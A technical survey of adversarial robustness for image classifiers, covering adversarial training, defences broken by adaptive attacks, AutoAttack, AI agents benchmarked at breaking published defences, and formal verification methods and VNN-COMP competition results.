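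With a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, the same change lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to MNIST being the easier task.

They also describe adversarial training as typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, report that an adversarial training iteration takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one when the attack uses ten steps. A rough count gives the same figure. Suppose a forward pass, a backward pass to the pixels and the calculation of the weight gradients each take one unit of compute, so that an ordinary iteration takes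 three. Ten attack steps take 20 units, because they need no weight gradients. TRADES then uses one unit for the reference prediction and six for an update on both the original and the altered images, which brings the total to 27 units, or nine times the ordinary three.

### Progress since 2017

The second term of TRADES needs no labels, so the network can also learn from unlabelled images. Training on more data has since been a main source of progress, first with unlabelled photographs and later with images made by generative models. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The first three rows and the last come from Croce and Hein's tests, and the rest from Bartoldson and colleagues.

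| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255** | | |
| PGD training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES, 2019 (ε = 0.031, or 7.9/255) | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Training with extra unlabelled images, 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Synthetic images, 79 million weights, 2024 | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| Synthetic images, largest model, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| **ImageNet, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255** | | |
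| PGD training, 2019 | 63.4% | 27.6% |

Clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have risen together, so the early loss of clean accuracy was partly due to a shortage of data and computing power. ImageNet is much harder, with a thousand classes and larger images. The model in the table classified barely a quarter of its images correctly under attack, even though the perturbations were limited to half the size allowed on CIFAR-10. That model dates from 2019, so current methods should do at least as well.

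### How far can more computing power go?

Ordinary classifiers get nearly all of CIFAR-10 right, and Bartoldson and colleagues asked why robust accuracy was still so far behind. They trained eight networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. For synthetic images as good as real ones, one formula is

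L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second. Neither affects E, the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power.

The formulas showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of training data it used. With the same amount of compute, a network less than a third of its size, trained on more images, raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. More compute produced a model with 73.7% robust accuracy, the highest figure at the time.

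Bartoldson and colleagues' long-range forecast is that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they estimate would take 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024 about 3,000 years. This is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for their best model, so the forecast extrapolates far beyond the data. A better training method would also change the constants. The shorter-range conclusion, that scale alone is an impractical way to close the gap, depends less on the exact numbers.

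To find out where the missing 10% comes from, three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled the best model. Assuming people would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set was 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they no longer clearly showed their labelled class. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

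The perturbations that fool an ordinary network at this budget look like faint noise, but fooling a robust network evidently requires changing what the picture shows. On images this small, the budget sometimes allows enough change that people also misread a blurred horse.

The attack targeted the network, not the people, so the human figure is not a robust accuracy in the usual sense. There were also only three raters, all from the team and with a stake in the result. Even if their judgement is right, invalid images account for only 28% of the network's errors. Excluding those images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the average human figure to 96.5%, so most of the gap is still a failure of the network.

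### Defences that alter the image or hide the gradient

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so many designers have looked for defences that need less and can be added to an existing classifier. These defences seemed to work because they made the gradient zero, random or hard to compute. That stops PGD, which follows the gradient, even if adversarial examples are as common as before. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* called this effect "obfuscated gradients".

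Compression and quantisation are the simplest case. Quantisation rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels, which is meant to erase small perturbations. Suppose the 256 brightness levels become eight bins of 32 levels each, and the attacker may change a value by up to 8. The attacker can push a value into the neighbouring bin if it lies within 8 levels of an edge, as half the levels in a bin do. After rounding, each of these values has changed by 32 levels, four times the attacker's budget. The rounding therefore removes some of the perturbation and enlarges the rest. But a rounding function is flat between its jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to follow. An attacker can get round this by rounding as usual on the forward pass and using the gradient of a smooth approximation on the backward pass.

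Randomised defences randomly resize or crop the image, delete random pixels, or switch off random parts of the network. An attack tuned to one random draw may fail on the next, and the gradient differs each time. But an attacker can target the average over all the draws, and averaging the gradient over a few dozen of them gives a usable direction. Croce and Hein averaged twenty gradients per step to test a 2019 defence by Yang and colleagues, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Its robust accuracy fell from the reported 40.8% to 18.2%. A version combined with adversarial training fell from 52.8% to 26.3%.

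Defensive distillation uses the softmax function to hide the gradient. The designer trains a network with its logits divided by a large number T, called the temperature, then trains a second network at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The designer sets T back to 1 when the second network is in use, so the softmax receives very large logits. If T was 100 and the network learned to give "cat" 0.88 and "dog" 0.12, their logits differ by 2 after the division and by 200 without it. At T = 1 the probability of "dog" is therefore about 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

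The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the image is

(p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i,

where the z are the logits. If p_y rounds to 1 and every other probability to 0, the gradient is exactly zero. Dividing all the logits by 100 brings it back without changing any label. Carlini and Wagner reported in 2016 that defensive distillation was not robust.

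Large logits can produce the same effect by accident. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were zero in nearly every coordinate, which made PGD with cross-entropy almost useless. Even their improved version of PGD left the model at 79.7% robust accuracy with the same loss. Attacks that did not depend on the size of the logits reduced its accuracy to 40.2%.

Purification tries to remove the perturbation with a generative model trained on ordinary images. In its current form, the defence adds random noise to the image, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps, and classifies the result. Designers hoped that the noise would mask the perturbation and that the diffusion model would restore only the natural image.

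The noise hides an attacker's changes less well than its size suggests. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, is about eight times as large as an 8/255 change to a single pixel value. But if the attacker changes all 3,072 values by this amount, the changes form a pattern with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, while the noise in the direction of that pattern has a standard deviation of only 0.25. The pattern therefore remains detectable in the noisy image, and the defence depends on how the diffusion model treats it.

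Purification can also lead to obfuscated gradients. Each run uses fresh random noise, and computing a gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so early tests could easily rely on approximate gradients. Later tests, which computed the gradients more accurately and averaged them over repeated runs, measured robust accuracy well below the first claims. Purification may still remove some perturbations, but its early figures are not comparable with those in the table above.

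### The re-evaluations

At the 2018 ICLR conference, a leading venue for machine learning, researchers presented a group of new defences that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* went on to break. Zhang and colleagues put the number that relied on obfuscated gradients at seven. They list results for four of these on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031:

- Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of on-off switches, fell to 0%.
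- Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, also fell to 0%.
- A defence based on local intrinsic dimensionality fell to 5%.
- PixelDefend, an early form of purification, fell to 9%.

The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept about 47% under PGD in the same comparison.

Designers knew about obfuscated gradients by 2020, but Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented thirteen defences that year. In 2022, Croce and colleagues broke nine more, which adapt the image or the network while it is in use. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis found ineffective.

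These counts show that passing peer review is poor evidence that a defence is robust. They don't give an overall failure rate, because researchers choose to attack defences that look breakable or interesting.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein tried to make at least part of the testing routine. They saw two common causes of bad evaluations: attacks with badly chosen settings, and reliance on a single kind of attack. AutoAttack has no settings to choose and combines four attacks:

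- A version of PGD maximises cross-entropy and adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when the loss stops improving, and continues from the best point so far.
- A second version uses a loss that does not depend on the size of the logits, and aims at up to nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's output scores, so hidden gradients do not affect it.

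The special loss in the second attack is the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

If "cat" is correct and the three highest logits are 10 for "cat", 7 for "dog" and 4 for "deer", the DLR is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4), or −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 still gives −0.5, so inflating the logits, as defensive distillation does, has no effect on the DLR. The value becomes positive when a wrong class has a higher logit than the correct one.

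Croce and Hein tested 49 published deterministic models with a set of four attacks, counting an image as robust only if all four failed on it. Robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported for all but one model. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One CIFAR-10 model went from 31.4% to 0%, and another from 66.9% to 26.9%. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost 3.0 points, and TRADES lost 3.4.

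Some of the four attacks succeed where others fail. On one CIFAR-10 model with 79.3% clean accuracy, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack reduced robust accuracy to 20.4%, compared with the 52.4% reported by the model's designers. On most other CIFAR-10 models, Square Attack was the weakest of the four.

RobustBench covers more than 120 models. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it lists each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, the two figures are usually close. One 2021 model, for example, has 58.63% under AutoAttack and 58.50% under the strongest known attack. RobustBench also restricts which models it admits, to exclude defences that merely make gradient attacks fail.

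That restriction reflects what AutoAttack misses. Its attacks are fixed in advance, so it is not an adaptive attack. If a defence rounds or compresses the image, the three gradient attacks may all fail for the same reason, leaving only Square Attack, which is limited to 5,000 queries. Randomised defences need a modified version, since FAB stops so close to the class boundary that a small random variation can undo its result. AutoAttack is also not designed to evade adversarial-input detectors. It covers attacks that limit the size of the perturbation, but not patch attacks. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test, and a model that passes may still fail against an attack designed for that model.

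### AI agents that re-test defences

An adaptive attack takes expert time because somebody has to read the defence's code, find what blocks the gradient and write a replacement. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can do this work. These agents are language models that can write files, run programs and revise their approach after seeing the results.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure this. They searched more than 600,000 research papers and found 211 diverse defences with published code. They could not get most of the code to run after a few hours of work, usually because it depended on outdated software. That left 51 implementations from 46 papers, and they added 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. An agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images.

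General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. An agent built for the task, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 real implementations (21%) and 13 of the 24 simplified ones. With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke more of the simplified ones (18) but fewer of the real ones (about one in eight). The attacks cost about $0.50 to $4 per defence, depending on the model.

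With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 implementations running in a usable form and obtained gradients from 22, so it never reached the attack itself on more than half of them. No model succeeded on any of the 16 implementations that used an early version of the TensorFlow software library. Because many failures were not caused by the defences, a success rate of 21% does not mean that 79% of the defences are robust. Carlini and colleagues also point out that not every success is a definitive break, because some implementations may have been simplified or badly tuned.

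Published attacks had already broken some of the defences, and the agent's memory of those attacks could have inflated its scores. But giving the agent the attack paper did not improve its results much, so memory was probably not a large factor.

These results come from models of early 2025 and probably understate what newer agents can do. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents searching for new attacks on language models found algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, and argues that any new defence should have to withstand such a search. If the approach works as well on images, designers could run a cheap independent test before publication. Tramèr and colleagues doubted in 2020 that adaptive evaluation could be automated, and the evidence so far on image defences is too old and limited to settle the question.

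### Signs of an untrustworthy evaluation

Many of the failures above left traces in the original results. A reader who can't re-run the tests can still look for these signs:

- Robust accuracy stays high at absurd budgets. On a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. Mądry and colleagues point to a paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7.
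- An attack without gradients does better than one with them. A white-box attacker has strictly more information, so this usually means that the gradients are misleading. The model on which Square Attack succeeded and FAB failed is an example.
- More attack steps make no difference, or a one-step attack does best. Against the network of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy fell from 56.1% with one step to 45.8% with twenty, as it should.
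- The designers used only transfer attacks. Adversarial examples built on an ordinarily trained copy of the same network left it with about 86% accuracy. A paper that stopped there would have reported nearly twice the true robustness.
- The attacks take no account of the defence. If the defence rounds, randomises, purifies or rejects images, the evaluation should say how the attack deals with that step. A statement that the designers ran PGD or AutoAttack is not enough.
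- Robust accuracy is far above that of adversarially trained networks of the same date, at almost no cost in clean accuracy or computing power. The model that fell from 66.9% to 26.9% had 92.8% clean accuracy at a time when the best robust models had about 90%. Real advances do occur, but they usually come with an explanation such as more data or a larger network.
- The paper omits the norm, the budget, the clean accuracy or the code. Without the code, nobody else can design an adaptive attack on the defence as its designers built it.

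## How can robustness be proved by calculating bounds, and for how large a network?

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no perturbation of an image within a given budget changes the classifier's label. The best verifiers can now decide most of researchers' test cases for image classifiers with a few million weights, at small budgets. Classifiers trained to make such proofs easier are much less accurate than ordinary ones.

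### The verification problem

For an altered image x′, the margin between the correct class y and a wrong class j is the difference between their logits, Z_y(x′) − Z_j(x′). The classifier is robust on the image x if the lowest margin over all wrong classes and all allowed alterations is positive:

min over x′ and j ≠ y of [ Z_y(x′) − Z_j(x′) ] > 0, with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

PGD searches for an image with a negative margin. Each allowed image it tries gives an upper bound on the minimum margin, but a proof needs a lower bound. Suppose the lowest margin PGD finds is 1.3. If a calculation shows that no allowed image has a margin below 0.2, the original image is certified robust. If the calculated lower bound is −0.4, the case is undecided, because either PGD missed an adversarial example or the bound is too loose.

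A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it can decide every case given enough time. The running time of complete methods can grow exponentially with network size, so researchers often use incomplete ones, which are faster but fail to certify some robust images (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026, *Cascading Robustness Verification*).

### Exact methods

In a ReLU network, each neuron either passes its input on unchanged (active) or outputs zero (inactive). Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming finds its lowest margin quickly. Some neurons are stable, meaning that no allowed alteration changes their state. The unstable neurons make the problem hard, because n of them can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states to examine, or about a billion for n = 30.

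Reluplex, published in 2017, extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. It first treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, then repairs pairs that break the ReLU rule. It splits a neuron into its two cases only when repairs keep failing.

Mixed-integer programming gives each unstable neuron a switch a that must be 0 or 1. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output h must satisfy

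h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

These conditions force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. A general-purpose solver can then search over the switches.

The standard test for exact methods is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 neurons, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. When researchers first verified these networks, checking a property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools decided all 186 properties within the limit of 116 seconds per property, and many took only two to five seconds. Much of this speed comes from calculating good bounds first, since these show which neurons are stable and which combinations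 the search can skip.

### Interval bounds

The simplest bounds are a lower and an upper limit on each value the network computes. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints c and vary by up to r on either side, the outputs of the layer z = Wx + b have midpoints Wc + b and vary by up to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU replaces any negative limit with zero. The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

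A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show where intervals fall short:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), y = h₁ − h₂.

Suppose each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network is safe if y stays above 0.2. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so h₁ has the same range, and h₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The lower bound on y is then 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, and the upper bound is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. These bounds do not prove that y stays above 0.2.

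The true value of y is always 0.5, because both neurons are active throughout the range and so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5). y could equal 0.1 only if h₁ were at its lowest while h₂ was at its highest, which is impossible because both increase with x₁ + x₂. Interval arithmetic treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, and in a deep network this kind of error can build up from layer to layer.

### Linear bounds

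CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Instead of two numbers, it gives each neuron two linear functions, one that is never above the neuron's output and one that is never below it. A stable neuron is already linear and needs no approximation. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u, the two functions are

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

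The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve over this range. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope α between 0 and 1.

The calculation starts at the output and works backwards. To find a lower bound on the margin, it replaces a hidden neuron by its lower line where the neuron's coefficient is positive and by its upper line where the coefficient is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain, which gives a bound of the form w·x′ + c. The lowest value of this expression over the allowed images is

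w·x + c − ε·Σ|wᵢ|.

The last term is the same worst-case shift that Goodfellow and colleagues calculated when attacking a linear classifier. In the example above, both neurons are stable and the input terms cancel, so w is zero. The bound is y ≥ 0.5, which is exact and proves that y stays above 0.2.

A wider range makes the same network harder to bound. Let each input lie between −0.25 and 0.5, so that the sum s = x₁ + x₂ lies between −0.5 and 1, and suppose the aim is to prove that y stays above −0.1. The true range of y is 0 to 0.5, so the statement is true. Intervals give only y ≥ −0.5. Both neurons are now unstable. The lower line for h₁ is α·s, and the upper line for h₂ works out as (s + 0.5)/3, which gives

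y ≥ α·s − (s + 0.5)/3.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the lowest value of this bound is −0.5, no better than the interval bound. With α = 1/3, the terms in s cancel and the bound is −0.17. A refinement called α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to search for good slopes, but here even the best slope is not enough to prove robustness.

Semidefinite programming gives tighter bounds, but it takes much longer and does not always finish. Maleki and colleagues tested a semidefinite method on MNIST digits, and it certified 22% of the inputs in 156 minutes. When they ran a faster linear method first and the semidefinite one only on the remaining images, the two methods certified 36% in 72 minutes. Combining them is sound because a valid proof from either one is enough to certify an image.

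### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound closes the remaining gap by combining bounds with the case-splitting of exact methods. Most tools begin with an attack such as PGD, since an adversarial example settles the case at once. If the attack fails, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The tool calculates a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, the proof is complete.
2. Otherwise the tool picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem in two, one case with the neuron active and one with it inactive.
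3. It calculates bounds for both cases and drops any case whose bound is positive.
4. It splits the remaining cases again, until none is left, an adversarial example turns up or time runs out.

In the wider example, the tool can split on h₁. If h₁ is active, s lies between 0 and 1 and h₁ = s. The input to h₂ then lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the upper line for h₂ becomes 0.5·s, and y ≥ 0.5·s ≥ 0. If h₁ is inactive, s is at most 0, both neurons output zero, and y = 0. This one split raises the lower bound on y from −0.17 to its true minimum of 0, which proves that y stays above −0.1.

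This worked in one step only because the range of h₂ was recalculated after the split on h₁. With the old upper line for h₂, the bound would have stayed at −0.17 in both cases, and the tool would have needed to split on h₂ as well. In a large network, recalculating every range after every split takes a lot of computation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Clip-and-Verify that tightens these inner ranges during the search. On one control problem, it cut the problem size and the running time by more than half.

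The leading tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which has won the competition every year since 2021. The β refers to a technique that includes the conditions created by each split in the bound calculation. The tool processes many cases at once on a graphics processor, and for smaller networks it can also use a mixed-integer solver. Its running time is still exponential in the worst case, because each split can double the number of open cases. A bound that is slightly too loose may therefore add thousands of cases.

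### Certified training

Ordinarily trained networks have many unstable neurons and loose bounds. Certified training makes the bounds part of the training loss. The simplest form calculates interval bounds for each training image, takes the lowest margin they allow for every wrong class, and trains the network as if those margins had occurred. This overstates the harm an alteration can do, because it uses a limit that no alteration can exceed, whereas PGD training uses the worst alteration that an attack finds and may understate the harm.

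The overstatement probably accounts for much of the lost clean accuracy. Suppose that the output y of the first example is the margin between two classes. The true margin is always 0.5, which gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.47. Interval training instead uses the worst-case margin of 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.64. It therefore changes the weights to narrow the interval, even though no attacker could lower the margin. Larger weights widen the intervals, so training favours networks whose outputs respond weakly to their inputs. Such networks are worse at telling similar classes apart.

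MTL-IBP, a method from 2024, mixes the two losses:

loss = (1 − κ) · (loss under PGD) + κ · (loss from interval bounds).

Setting κ = 0 gives adversarial training, and κ = 1 gives pure interval training. A small κ reduces clean accuracy less but leaves looser intervals, so a branch-and-bound tool must then compute tighter bounds to verify the trained network.

For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet contains 64 × 64-pixel photographs in 200 classes.

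| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

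At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the certified CNN-7's accuracy on unaltered images is 30 percentage points lower than that of the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. However, its robust accuracy of 35.49% is proven, while the other network's 44.0% under AutoAttack is only an upper bound. The best adversarially trained model of 2024 has far higher clean and robust accuracy than either, but it is much larger and was trained on many millions of synthetic images.

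The last column shows how much a better verifier could add. At 8/255, counting every undecided image as robust would raise the CNN-7's certified accuracy by only 1.34 points, so the main limit is the network itself. Verification time matters more at 2/255. The wide network has lower certified accuracy than the narrow one, but it could be robust on up to 74.6% of the images, compared with 72.6% for the narrow network. The wide network may be more robust, with the verifier too slow to prove it.

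In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 cases timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, the timeouts alone took almost 35 days of computing.

### Classifier results from the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP runs all tools on cloud computers of equal cost. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a correct counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer costs 150, and an undecided instance scores nothing. (A counterexample is an input that breaks the property. For a robustness property it is an adversarial example.)

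In the main track, α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%. That figure is a poor guide to performance on images, because 1,080 of the instances concern a text classifier with 30 inputs and about 4,000 weights. Results on the image classifiers vary much more. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on them.

| Image classifiers | Weights | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
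|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10, ε = 1/255 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binary networks, traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These shares are not certified accuracies. For the first three rows, the designers removed images that plain CROWN could already verify, to leave only the harder ones. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then α-CROWN without splitting, proved none of the ResNet instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 266.

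The number of weights is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers are tiny, but they contain softmax functions and products of variables, which are harder to bound than ReLUs. The traffic-sign networks limit weights and hidden values to −1 and 1 so that they need little computation to run in a car. Linear functions approximate the jump between these two values badly. No tool proved robustness for any of the 45 traffic-sign instances, though 36 of them could not have been proved, because α,β-CROWN found counterexamples.

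Kaulen also selected 60 instances from his six networks for a separate benchmark, Challenging Certified Training. For each network he took two that α,β-CROWN had decided within 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. In the competition, with an average limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN decided 38 of the 60, finding 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. The next three tools decided 33, 20 and 16. The conditions were favourable, since the networks had been trained for verification and the largest budget was 8/255, but the best tool still left 22 instances undecided.

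### Why VGG-16 appears in the results

VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, has 138 million weights and 150,528 input values, making it far larger than any other network in the table. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances, and three other tools each proved 15 or 16. These results might suggest that verification now works on networks of this size.

The instances differ in how much of the image the attacker may change, from a single pixel to all of them. If only one pixel can change, most neurons in the early layers receive the same input, because a convolutional filter covers a small area. The effect spreads in later layers, but if the change is small, few neurons switch state, and the tool has to examine only those few, however many weights the network has.

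Altering every pixel is a more serious test, but its difficulty depends on the budget ε. If ε is small enough, few neurons are unstable even in a very large network, and the linear bounds are nearly exact. The benchmark's description gives the number of altered pixels but not the size of the change. No tool found a counterexample in any of the 18 instances, and four tools proved most of them, which suggests that the changes are small.

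There is also no certified accuracy for VGG-16. Measuring it would require testing a representative sample of images at one fixed budget and counting the failures. At 20 minutes per image, the average the competition allows, the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would take nearly two years on one machine. The results show that current tools can load a network of this size and prove selected local properties of it. To certify ordinary ImageNet classifiers at useful budgets, researchers mostly use sampling methods, which don't trace the network's calculations.

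### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers contain bugs like other software, so their proofs can be wrong. In the main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 955 penalised answers for a new tool, Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and between 1 and 14 for each of five others (α,β-CROWN had one). These counts include both false proofs and invalid or missing counterexamples. Agate's designer attributes much of its poor result to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Such errors are less serious than false proofs, which can lead people to believe that an unsafe network is safe.

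False proofs are also harder to catch. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they penalise a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT, which finished tenth overall, claimed proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. This could be a real advance, but ACT proved only 35 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances and gave 10 wrong answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark's designers had already removed images on which a long PGD attack succeeded, so few counterexamples were left to expose a false proof. They warn that the benchmark may not reveal soundness errors.

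Two benchmarks test whether verifiers give correct answers. SAT ReLU turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks. SoundnessBench contains networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding. On SoundnessBench's 60 instances, α,β-CROWN gave 14 accepted proofs, 45 valid counterexamples and one penalised answer, while NeuralSAT had eight penalised answers.

Rounding can cause errors even in a program without bugs. Most verification methods assume exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first result is rounded back to 100,000,000. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two machines that add up the terms in the same layer in a different order can therefore get slightly different logits, and if the margin is close to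 zero, they may give different labels. A certificate that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold when the network runs on a particular chip.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) lists evidence that this happens in practice. In 2021, Jia and Rinard found counterexamples to robustness claims and built networks that exploit the errors of incomplete verifiers. In a 2025 benchmark aimed at rounding errors, 3% of the tools' verdicts were wrong. In the 2025 competition, the same verification could give different results on different hardware.

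One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the calculated range always contains the true one. The French research institute CEA-List claims this kind of soundness for its tool PyRAT when the tool runs on an ordinary processor. The fastest tools rely on graphics processors, and α,β-CROWN can use either 32-bit or 64-bit numbers.

The competition changed its rules in 2026 for the same reason. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another could refute it, and both would count as correct. Now the altered input must obey the limits exactly. A counterexample whose output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001 still earns points, but it does not count against another tool's proof. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program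 can check. The checker could be much simpler than the verifier, and users would need to trust only the checker.

### A verifier written by a coding model

Vibecheck was the runner-up in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, one of the competition's organisers, created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It scored 2,278.6 points against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN, and decided 3,108 instances against 3,164. It also found a counterexample for one of the Challenging Certified Training instances that α,β-CROWN left undecided. Its techniques are mostly known: linear bounds with optimised slopes, mixed-integer programming, and branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. Wehbe and Bak say their version of branch-and-bound on a graphics processor may be new.

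Vibecheck received no penalties in the main track, while α,β-CROWN and most other tools received some. This is good evidence that it has few gross errors, but weaker evidence that it is sound, because the competition can miss a false proof and a program that a model wrote largely by itself may contain parts that no person has examined closely. Checkable proofs would matter more for such tools, because they would make it less important who or what wrote the code.

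### Differences between training runs

A network's certified accuracy also depends on chance. A number called the seed determines the random weights that training starts from and the random order of the training images. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the seed, stopping each when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

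At ε = 0.007, the networks had certificates for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. The best and worst networks were 83 points apart, although the standard deviation of their clean accuracy was only 0.057 points. On a second task, recognising frost in images of the Martian surface, the standard deviation of the certified share was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on ε. Le and Cao compared these figures with eleven papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest improvement claimed in these papers was 9.85 points.

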